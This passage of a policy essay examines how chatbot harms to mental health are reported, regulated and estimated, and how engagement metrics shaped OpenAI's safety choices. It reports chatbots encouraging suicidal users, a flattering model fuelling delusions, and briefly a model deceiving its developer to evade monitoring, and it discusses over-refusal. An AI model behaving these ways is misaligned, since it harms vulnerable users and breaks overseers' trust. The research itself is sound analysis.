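| Receding | Falling or steady | Falling |

If the evidence is too weak to choose, the analyst says so and leaves the question unclassified.

The researchers tried this on conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted how often a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

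The AI Incident Database had a different problem, which was that a company's honest estimate made the record look thousands of times worse. The estimated number of harms in the database's matching entries rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Most of this increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot characters designed to promote harm.

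The researchers' main estimate, based on OpenAI's published figures and the growth in chatbot use, was that conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million and bad responses from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%, and they classified the trend as "mitigating". Allowing for uncertainty, they gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%.

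The direction is plausible, since OpenAI improved its models' replies in 2025, but the totals, which count bad replies rather than injuries, are much less reliable. The researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT and that the share of users showing suicidal intent stayed the same for two years. They also took the rate of bad replies from OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, so they probably overestimated how many bad replies real users received.

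Mengesha and colleagues needed OpenAI's figures to make any estimate, so outside reporting can't replace data from the companies. A regulator could require every large developer to say how many people use its chatbot each month and roughly how many discuss their health, money or suicidal thoughts with it. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments request such data and link it to incident reports. They warn that some of it may be commercially sensitive. However, rounded totals would be enough for such estimates.

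### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the best-known American law on reporting AI incidents. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

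A user's suicide or psychosis almost certainly wouldn't count as an incident under California's SB 53. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds. One is a death or injury resulting from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's parameters. Another is a death or injury resulting from a loss of control over the model. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, even if nobody is injured.

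The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and injured about 25, so it would fall short of the threshold of 50 even if ChatGPT had contributed to it. A thousand separate suicides would also fall short, because each is its own incident. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't count either, since nobody was hurt. If it had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia, although the report would have gone to California.

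There is a good argument for such a narrow definition. The law is about catastrophes, and an office that received thousands of reports about distressed users might overlook one about a biological weapon. But some other law then has to cover harm to individuals, and so far none does it well.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Would one user's suicide count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Almost certainly not |
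| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same incidents | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| California SB 243 | How often a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | Yearly, from July 2027 | No, only the referrals |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Possibly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 10 days for a death | Only if the chatbot is high-risk |

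Sidhu and colleagues explain that an earlier version of the RAISE Act had its own definition of a safety incident, but the final version adopts California's. New York's reports will therefore cover the same kinds of rare events as California's, though New York will receive them sooner.

As enacted in October 2025, SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, requires companies to have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. If the law had applied to ChatGPT in Adam Raine's case, the 100 or more times it directed him to seek help might have been counted, but his death would not have been. The count also doesn't cover psychosis, and it could rise because more people were in distress, because more people used the chatbot, or because the company had made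 the chatbot quicker to suggest a crisis line.

The EU's definition is the broadest. A "serious incident" includes one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, which could cover a suicide or a psychotic episode. But the fixed deadlines are for high-risk systems, a legal category that is based mostly on uses such as hiring and usually doesn't include general chatbots. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

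Developers may dispute that their models caused a harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that takes this view may decide it has nothing to report. The rule for drugs avoids this problem by requiring a report even when the company thinks its product was not to blame.

These laws do little for families who want to warn others. California allows members of the public to report critical safety incidents, but they have to explain why the event qualifies, and the state isn't required to review their reports, only those from developers. The state exempts individual reports from public records requests and will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues write that reports in Europe go to different authorities and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

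A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for harm. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never follows up with its users has less to report than one that does. Regulators should therefore also require companies to look for harm. The EU already requires some monitoring after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how companies should analyse the data. The EU could ask companies to contact a random sample of flagged users who have agreed to be contacted, and to publish how many they reached.

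### False reports, publicity and paperwork

Critics of public reporting have good reason to worry about false reports, because a few fakes can change the result when there are few genuine reports. In our example, a company's supporters could halve the odds ratio, from 4.1 to about 2.0, by sending ten invented reports of delusions involving its rivals' models.

An agency can guard against false reports by checking a sample of them, asking for chat logs, and giving more weight to cases a doctor has confirmed. It shouldn't reject a report just because there is no log, since relatives often can't get into the user's account. But it should have several confirmed cases before it publicly blames a product.

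News coverage will also cause surges in reports. If a newspaper article about one model tripled that model's delusion reports from 20 to 60, the odds ratio would rise from 4.1 to 12.2. If the article was about chatbots in general and tripled the reports about all of them, the ratio would stay at 4.1. So comparing products helps when publicity affects them all, but not when it affects only one.

Reports that follow an article may still be true, so the agency should ask when each harm took place. If most of the new reports describe events from before the article, the agency has found cases it had missed, and it shouldn't announce that the problem is getting worse.

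The burden depends on what companies have to report. If OpenAI had to report every user who showed signs of suicidal planning, it would send more than a million reports a week, too many for anyone to read. A duty limited to known outcomes, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would be much lighter. If a developer learned of 2,000 of these a year and spent three hours on each, it would need three or four full-time employees. Smaller companies could use a short form, and any company could report known, less serious problems in a periodic summary, as drug companies do.

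Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them in court. The FDA's rules say that a report isn't necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and an AI law could say the same. Complete secrecy would go too far. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety where governments have promised companies full confidentiality. An agency could keep patients' names and chats private but publish, every three months, the number of reports about each product and the number of people who use it.

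## Whether small numbers mean little harm

An agency that collected reports well might still receive only a few thousand a year about chatbots that a billion people use every week. Some people would conclude that chatbots are fairly safe, and others that most of the harm had gone unreported, but the count alone can't show who is right.

### Why the harm might be small

OpenAI made a mild version of this argument when it published its estimates of users in crisis. It wrote that emotional distress is "universally present in human societies", so some will appear in ChatGPT conversations as more people use it.

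In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, Masley (2025) roughly estimated that 18 million people, or one in 444, have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder with religious delusions. At that rate, if a billion people use chatbots every week, about 2.25 million of them are already prone to such delusions. Masley assumed, from a news report, that 10,000 users had come to believe a chatbot was God. That is one user in 100,000, and equal to less than half a percent of the number already prone. Masley thinks any product as popular as YouTube will have thousands of users with delusions about it, and that without ChatGPT these people would probably have found similar material through Google.

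A survey of blog readers also suggests that few healthy people become psychotic. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asked 4,156 readers whether anybody close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and they reported 77 cases. If each reader has about 150 relatives, colleagues and close friends, that is one case per 8,100 people, which the blog rounds to one in 10,000 a year. The blog tested the method by asking the same readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the true rates.

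Sixty of the cases readers reported were clearly described and seemed to fit. In these, 19 people were already psychotic, 19 had other risk factors such as drug use, and 16 had only picked up some odd ideas. The other six had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor, which suggests a rate of about one in 100,000 a year.

In hospital records from Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues also found a lot of earlier mental illness. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital.

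### Why the true number might be much larger

People who disagree treat every count as a minimum. Hospital figures, for instance, leave out everyone who never mentions a chatbot to a doctor.

Vanderbilt's search seems to have missed some cases. It found about eight patients a year for the whole medical centre, but one psychologist there reported seven in a single year, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Either that psychologist saw most of the centre's cases, or many cases were missing from the records.

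A few records can also represent harm to many people. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, has one entry for each malware campaign or attack, however many victims it had.

Many people can be harmed even when the rate is low. Anthropic's researchers wrote of their own findings that "even these low rates translate to meaningful absolute numbers", according to Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic*. If the blog's strict estimate of one in 100,000 applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, 8,000 people with no known risk factor would become psychotic each year. The looser estimate would give 80,000.

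Earlier illness doesn't show that a crisis would have happened anyway. Astral Codex Ten describes how someone with well-controlled bipolar disorder can become manic after losing a few nights' sleep to a deadline. A chatbot that keeps such a person up until dawn could do the same. Without it, the episode might have come ten years later or never. The strict estimate leaves out everyone like this, so it is a poor measure of harm.

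Masley also argued that delusions about chatbots seemed to spread in April and May 2025 because ChatGPT's user base had roughly doubled. But OpenAI was running its most flattering models at the time, which could also explain the rise.

The disagreement is about two unknown shares:

Harm caused = cases counted × share the chatbot caused / share of all cases counted

The notes of 38 Danish patients suggested harm from a chatbot. If chatbots worsened the illness of half of these patients, and the search found one case in 20, chatbots harmed 380 patients. If chatbots worsened the illness of only a tenth, and the search found half of all cases, they harmed about eight. So 38 is a minimum for the number of patients whose notes would suggest harm to a researcher, but not for the number whom chatbots made worse.

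### Deaths that would have happened anyway

The coincidence argument is easiest to test on suicide, because countries count suicides. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that there were 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, the latest year for which it has data, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). If ChatGPT's weekly users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, the number of deaths each year would be

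800,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 71,200

With the rounder rate of 9, it would be 72,000. This is the number we should expect if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody. OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly made a similar calculation, taking 10% of about 15,000 suicides a week to get 1,500 ChatGPT users a week (Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?*). The 1,500 figure doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect, though people have since shared it online as a count of deaths linked to ChatGPT.

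The true figure depends on who the users are. The WHO's regional rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would put the total between 32,000 and 92,000. A count of deaths among users is not evidence that ChatGPT caused them. Even 10,000 suicides among people who had used ChatGPT in the week before they died would be far fewer than expected by coincidence alone.

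But the argument doesn't show that the effect is zero. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 1%, it would add or prevent 712 deaths a year, and the total would stay close to 71,000.

National statistics wouldn't reveal a change that small. In Spain, suicides fell from 4,227 in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, to 3,808 in 2025, according to Euronews' *World Suicide Prevention Day* (2026). That rules out a huge rise, but not a small effect. If chatbots had raised the 2025 total by 1%, they would have contributed to about 38 deaths, and suicides would still have fallen by 145 from the year before.

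The coincidence argument is also about how many users die, not about what ChatGPT wrote to them. To judge how much a dangerous reply contributes to a suicide, researchers would need to know how often ChatGPT gives similar replies to suicidal people who survive.

Even then, it would be hard to explain any single death. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* retells the story of a woman who survived a suicide attempt she had decided on within a single evening. If her psychiatrist had asked about self-harm at their last session, she would truthfully have said she wasn't considering it. Her story is a good reason not to blame a chatbot too quickly, but it also suggests that what a chatbot writes during a crisis that develops within hours could matter a great deal.

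### Three percentages that look alike

Three published figures seem to agree that trouble affects somewhere between one person in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

| Source | Figure | What counts as a case | Share of whom | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in chats | Active ChatGPT users | One week |
| Danish records | 0.07% (38 of 53,974) | Notes that suggest a chatbot worsened any psychiatric symptom | Psychiatric patients | About 33 months |
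| Vanderbilt records | 0.013% (28 of 215,712) | A psychotic disorder, with notes that chatbot use made it worse | Mental health patients | About 40 months |

OpenAI's classifiers flagged signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT had contributed to it. A man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and tells ChatGPT about the voices he hears may count towards OpenAI's figure even if the reply helps him, but he would not count in either hospital study. A patient whose eating disorder got worse after a chatbot helped her count calories could count in the Danish study, but not in the other hospital study or OpenAI's figure.

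OpenAI's percentage and the Danish one match by coincidence. If the Danish researchers had continued for another year, they would almost certainly have found more cases, and their percentage would probably have risen. OpenAI's figure covers a single week, so it doesn't accumulate cases over time.

Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% of patients doesn't confirm OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, although they write that it "converges with" them. It is less than a fifth of the estimate for users. It is close to the estimate for messages, but the two aren't comparable, because a share of messages gives more weight to people who send more of them.

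Mental health patients should also have much higher rates of psychosis than ordinary ChatGPT users, so if the two studies had measured the same thing, similar rates would be a puzzle rather than a confirmation. Bergson and colleagues describe their figure as the rate among patients diagnosed with psychosis, but they divided by all mental health patients, most of whom presumably had no such diagnosis. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, for example, the rate among that 5% would be about 0.26%, 20 times the figure they give.

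The two hospital studies can at least be compared with each other. Eleven of the 38 Danish patients had delusions. That is 0.02% of all patients in the Danish study, not far from Vanderbilt's 0.013%. But both studies relied on what doctors happened to write down, so the rates may be similar because doctors in both countries seldom ask about chatbots.

### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases nobody has recorded. Ecologists developed it to count animals such as fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch more. If a quarter of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

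The same can be done with two lists of people. Suppose reporters have found 50 severe cases and lawyers have filed suits over 40, and ten cases are on both lists. Ten of the 40 court cases had appeared in the press, so reporters seem to find about a quarter of all cases. Their 50 would then be a quarter of 200:

Total = 50 × 40 / 10 = 200

The two lists together contain 80 different people, so about 120 are on neither.

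Comparing two sources of case reports can show how much ordinary reporting misses. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* compared telephone surveillance in an Italian region with hospital records. The telephone system had found 0.54 cases per 100,000 children a year, but the overlap between the two sources suggested a true rate of 3.84, about seven times as high.

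With only ten shared cases, chance can change the estimate a lot. A standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 110 to 270 for our example. Mistakes in matching people also affect the estimate. If two of the ten were anonymous in the press and researchers failed to recognise them in the court papers, it would rise from 200 to 250.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent. Suppose six of the ten people on both lists sued only because a lawyer read about them in a newspaper. They tell us nothing about how well reporters find cases, since they would not be on the second list if reporters hadn't found them first. Without those six, there are 34 lawsuits and four shared cases:

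Total = 50 × 34 / 4 = 425

So the original estimate of 200 was less than half what it should have been. If the press had covered every lawsuit, all 40 would be on both lists and the method would give a total of 50, as though reporters had missed nobody.

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such people "precaptured". They compare this to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them again in the second. In one simulation of 200,000 people, they referred some members of two lists to a third. A standard analysis that treated the lists as independent estimated the population at only 154,400.

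More lists don't necessarily solve the problem. Jones and colleagues also looked at real records of people in England with serious drug problems who were known to officials through treatment, arrest or probation. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. Only knowing how people moved between the lists could help researchers choose between the models.

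Some people also have little chance of being on any list. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. An American family with a ChatGPT log may attract both a reporter and a lawyer, while a man who lives alone and is harmed by a little-known companion app may attract neither. The lists then share many of the same easy-to-find cases, which again makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if reporters prefer cases of strange delusions and lawyers prefer deaths, because the lists would then overlap less than they would by chance.

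Researchers should therefore record how each chatbot case came to light. They could ask every plaintiff whether a news story led to the suit, then repeat the calculation without those who say yes. A list of cases from hospitals that ask every patient about chatbots would be better, because it would depend less on publicity. But the result would estimate the total number of cases, whether or not a chatbot caused them.

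### Finding out what chatbots cause

A randomised release, in which chance decides who gets a new safety feature first, is the best way to test whether the feature affects harm. A large developer has enough users to study even suicide this way. Suppose it gave the feature to a random half of its 800 million users for a year. If the feature did nothing, about 35,600 people in each half would die by suicide, and the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2% in suicides between the halves.

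The developer would have to find out who had died, which it can't do for most accounts. A more realistic trial might take place in one country, with 20 million users who had agreed to let researchers match them to the death register. It could detect a difference of about 13%. Detecting a smaller effect would require measuring a more common outcome, such as hospital admissions for self-harm.

Randomised releases only test changes that a company plans to make gradually. When it replaces a model for everyone at once, researchers can check whether clinics see fewer cases afterwards. They need to account for the trend before the change, because comparing averages alone can make the new model look worse than it is. Suppose clinics recorded 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 cases in the six months before a change, and 18 in each of the six months after it. The average rose from 15 to 18, but it would have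 risen to 27 if the earlier trend had continued.

Alotaibi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 and psychiatric inpatient admissions at a Saudi tertiary hospital, 2017-2024*, used eight years of records for this reason, because admissions had already been rising before the pandemic. They used an interrupted time series, which in its simplest form is

y = a + bt + D × (c + ds)

Here y is the number of cases at time t, a is the starting level and b is the existing trend. D is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and s is the time since the change. The analyst wants to know c, the sudden jump, and d, the change in the trend.

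Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version to AI companions in *Disrupted Companionship*. They collected 30 occasions when a company altered or withdrew one, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, and had enough data to analyse 19. They used classifiers to estimate the share of posts in each product's Reddit forum expressing anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and other distress, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to help account for wider trends.

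Anxiety, stress and suicidal expression rose immediately after these changes. Suicidal expression and several other kinds of distress rose more when users lost something that had kept the relationship going. Withdrawing a harmful model can therefore cause distress, and clinics might see more patients in the first few weeks even if the replacement is safer. Researchers should plan in advance to look at later months too.

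The study probably exaggerates how upsetting a typical change is. Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost their companion entirely or there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. Upset users may also have posted more than usual, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody felt worse.

Researchers using hospital data would need to allow for doctors becoming more aware of chatbots. They could compare patients who used the replaced model with patients who used another company's chatbot over the same months. If doctors were simply asking about chatbots more often, both groups should grow.

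Researchers can also look for a dose-response relationship, in which more use goes with more harm. If people who use a chatbot for three hours a day develop psychosis more often than people who use it for one hour, and light users develop it least often, the chatbot becomes a more plausible cause. But early mania also keeps people awake and talking, so the illness could be causing the heavy use. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they took people who were well in January, recorded their use that month, and checked who had fallen ill by June. A developer could also run an experiment that changes how much people use the chatbot, for example by randomly varying how soon they get a reminder to take a break.

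The best answer to "they were already ill" may be to compare people with themselves. Suppose researchers obtain a year of chat logs from each of 100 people who went into hospital with psychosis. On average they used a chatbot heavily for 10 weeks and lightly for 42, so there are 1,000 heavy weeks and 4,200 light ones. If 40 admissions happened in heavy weeks and 60 in light weeks, the ratio of the two rates is

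(40/1,000) / (60/4,200) = 2.8

A person's genes, childhood and past diagnoses are the same in both kinds of week, so they can't explain the difference. A break-up, a drug binge or the illness itself could still explain it, because each might lead to both heavy use and an admission. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying weeks when use fell for outside reasons, such as a new limit on free messages. If admissions also fell in those weeks, illness would be a less likely explanation.

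### Benefits that leave no record

A crisis that a chatbot averts doesn't lead to a lawsuit or a hospital admission. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) calls it both horrifying and hopeful that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Some of them may have nobody else to tell in the middle of the night. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which mostly warns about chatbots and mental illness, also cites users who reported greater happiness and fewer suicidal thoughts.

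The coincidence argument also applies to these reports. At the worldwide rate, about 1,370 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, nearly 99.9% of that group would survive the week. A survivor who credits ChatGPT may be right, but most survivors would have lived without it.

Randomised trials and self-comparisons can detect benefits as well as harms, as long as researchers look for both. If they measure only harms, a developer could make a chatbot look safer by having it refuse to discuss suicide. Courts would have fewer alarming transcripts to read, but nobody would count the people who had lost the chance to talk. Masley has a related worry that safeguards for a few vulnerable users restrict everyone else's freedom.

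Suppose a chatbot prevents 500 suicides a year and contributes to 300. The press and the courts could see some of the 300 and almost none of the 500, so they would misjudge the overall effect. But the company shouldn't use the 500 to excuse the 300. If the deaths come from a fault that can be fixed, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations, the company can prevent many of them and still help the people it already helps.

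## Whether blind spots distort safety priorities

A company can work on only a few faults at a time, so it has to decide which harms to address first. If it ranks them by the number of cases it has seen, it will favour the harms that are easy to see.

Suppose harm A happens to 1,000 users a year and the company has a 1% chance of detecting each case, while harm B happens to 100 users a year and the chance is 20%. The company sees 10 cases of A and 20 of B, and concludes that B is twice as common, when A is ten times as common. If the two are equally serious and the company has the resources to halve only one of them, halving B prevents 50 cases a year, while halving A would have prevented 500.

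The mistake can then get worse. The staff who work on B write tests for it and improve its detector. Suppose that after a year they have halved B to 50 cases and raised the chance of detecting each one to 50%. The company now sees 25 cases, five more than before, so B seems to be growing and its team asks for more money. The company still sees only 10 cases of A, because nobody has worked on it.

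Staff also write tests mostly for failures they already know about. A new model that passes all of these tests can look safe even if it makes an untested harm more common. If managers set a target for passing the tests, teams have little reason to look for failures that would require new ones.

### Daily users and break reminders

OpenAI's decisions in 2025 show how this can happen. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because staff had until then cared more about impressive research than about usage. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

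The company chose HH, the flattering update of April 2025, over several other candidates partly because of that measure. According to four employees, users in a small trial group were more likely to come back to HH daily. The company released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it flattered users too much and pushed too hard to keep them talking, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

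OpenAI later wrote that it had weighed good test results against "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that the testers had noticed a "blind spot" in its other measurements. Some of its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the pre-release checks. The company therefore had no figures for how much HH flattered people, although it had figures for how much they liked it.

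Break reminders, the idea that came out of the MIT study, had a similar disadvantage. The safety researchers who suggested them weren't sure how hard to push the product team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the idea lapsed for months. An effective reminder reduces the time people spend on ChatGPT, and OpenAI could measure that drop the next day, but it had no way to count the breakdowns a reminder might prevent. The study hadn't tested reminders, so the researchers couldn't say how many breakdowns to expect them to prevent.

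OpenAI introduced the reminders on 4 August 2025, more than four months after publishing the study, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it didn't measure success by "time spent or clicks", Madhyamam reported. When eight states sued in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, the company listed break reminders among its safeguards (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

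### Blindness or commercial pressure?

OpenAI may have neglected these harms because it couldn't see them, or because preventing them would have meant losing users. If the second explanation is right, better measurement won't be enough.

There is some evidence that blind spots distort safety priorities. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "a primary focus", and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier. Once it had more evidence, it released a model that flattered users less, searched chats for signs of distress and added emotional reliance to its standard tests.

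But some employees had seen the danger years before. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some users became distraught when it started charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI could also have tested for flattery earlier, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

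Reporters who investigate a disaster look for people who predicted it. We don't know how many of the other dangers OpenAI's staff warned about in 2020 never occurred, so it is hard to judge how much attention Krueger's warning deserved at the time.

October 2025 is a fairer test, because by then OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The pressure to increase use therefore continued after OpenAI could see signs of the problem.

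Published research also gives some evidence on both explanations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives, but the universities' share was only 6%, and universities don't sell chatbots. Universities also can't study conversations that companies won't share, so a lack of data may explain much of their neglect. The comparison is rough because it relies on keywords in titles and abstracts, and companies don't publish all their research.

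Commercial pressure probably explains the release of HH better than blindness does, because people at OpenAI had noticed the problem and the company released it anyway. Blindness better explains why OpenAI took until the autumn to estimate how many users were in crisis. But the company had chosen to measure daily use years before it measured distress, so its blindness was partly a result of its commercial priorities.

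### Incidents involving children

A company can also miss a harm by testing only the model when the problem lies in how people use it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have, and classified each by its main type of failure. Most came from the OECD's monitor. The incidents involved many kinds of AI besides chatbots, including image generators and driverless cars.

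| Main type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone can't anticipate the most commonly reported harms. In one incident, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a safety rule. In another incident, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector's mistake was ordinary, but it became serious because nobody checked the alert before the police acted.

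The researchers inferred the contrast from their counts of failures and, despite the paper's title, didn't run any benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model. The counts depend on judgement. Agreement between the two people who classified a sample of incidents was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the researchers treat these findings as provisional.

Better tests could also have caught some of the 779 incidents in the first row. The researchers included Snapchat's chatbot in that row because it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A tester posing as a 13-year-old could have discovered that before launch. The study therefore gives more support to the view that companies' tests are too narrow than to the view that tests can't find these problems.

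Jiao and colleagues also warn that public reports favour sudden, shocking events. Dependence on a chatbot develops slowly and in private, and may never lead to a single reportable event. The researchers counted 316 incidents of sexualisation, such as fake nude images of classmates, and 79 of addiction or compulsive use. If a case of compulsive use is less than a quarter as likely to be reported, compulsive use is the more common of the two. That seems quite possible, because fake images that spread through a school may involve dozens of families and the police, while a child who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day may worry only their parents. However, many victims of fake images keep quiet too, so the counts alone can't show which harm is more common.

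### Harms nobody has seen yet

Some harms deserve priority before they have ever occurred. OpenAI checks its most capable models before release for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it would be absurd to wait for an attack before doing so. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that a model will help somebody kill a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, even though there will almost certainly be none on record.

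People who take this view would base priorities on how bad a harm could be and how plausible it is, rather than on any counts. They are right about catastrophes. But OpenAI's debates in 2020 show that harm to individual users was foreseeable too, so a company that followed this principle consistently would have started testing for it long before 2025.

Estimates of catastrophic risk are also very uncertain. If the chance in our example were one in 1,000, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year, but at one in a million it would be one death a year. A company could use numbers like these to justify almost any budget. It would do better to fund work on catastrophes separately, and use evidence about actual cases to divide the rest of its safety budget.

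Blind spots do less damage when one fix reduces several kinds of harm. A less flattering chatbot should be safer both for a man with delusions and for a woman about to put her savings into a bad business, even if the company has counted only cases involving delusions. But it won't do much for the targets of scams.

### Correcting too far

Companies can also overreact to the cases they do see. After OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 its default model in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October Sam Altman wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers can now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky". A critic could say that OpenAI made the chatbot worse for hundreds of millions of people because of a few dozen tragic stories.

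This is a real danger, particularly if a company responds to one terrible death by refusing to discuss suicide with anyone. But complaints about coldness are also a biased sample. A user who dislikes the new tone can complain the same day, while a user who would have become delusional with the old model doesn't know that the change helped. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or actions.

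Outside tests suggest that OpenAI had not overcorrected on mental health with GPT-5, though some users thought it had. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave advice more specific to each condition. But it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, although OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards for long conversations. Researchers at MIT found that it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The model was therefore still weak on the slow harms that are hardest to count.

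### Reasons not to look

A company that studies the harm its product does may create evidence against itself. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, survivors allege that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). If OpenAI had never searched for violent plans, that claim would have been much harder to make. Fortune (2026) warned that a legal duty to act on worrying chats could lead AI companies to monitor less, in the hope of avoiding liability for threats they don't know about.

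Social media companies have already faced this problem. In March 2026, a jury found by ten votes to two that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* advises company lawyers that any internal debate about engagement features is now potential evidence. In 2021, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked the company's research on harm to teenagers. Meta has done far less self-critical research since then, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*.

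Court documents show how this can happen inside a company. In an October 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia described messages from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers recorded lawyers' advice to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of research on harm to teenagers. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, and ruled that it couldn't keep the messages secret as legal advice. She did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct.

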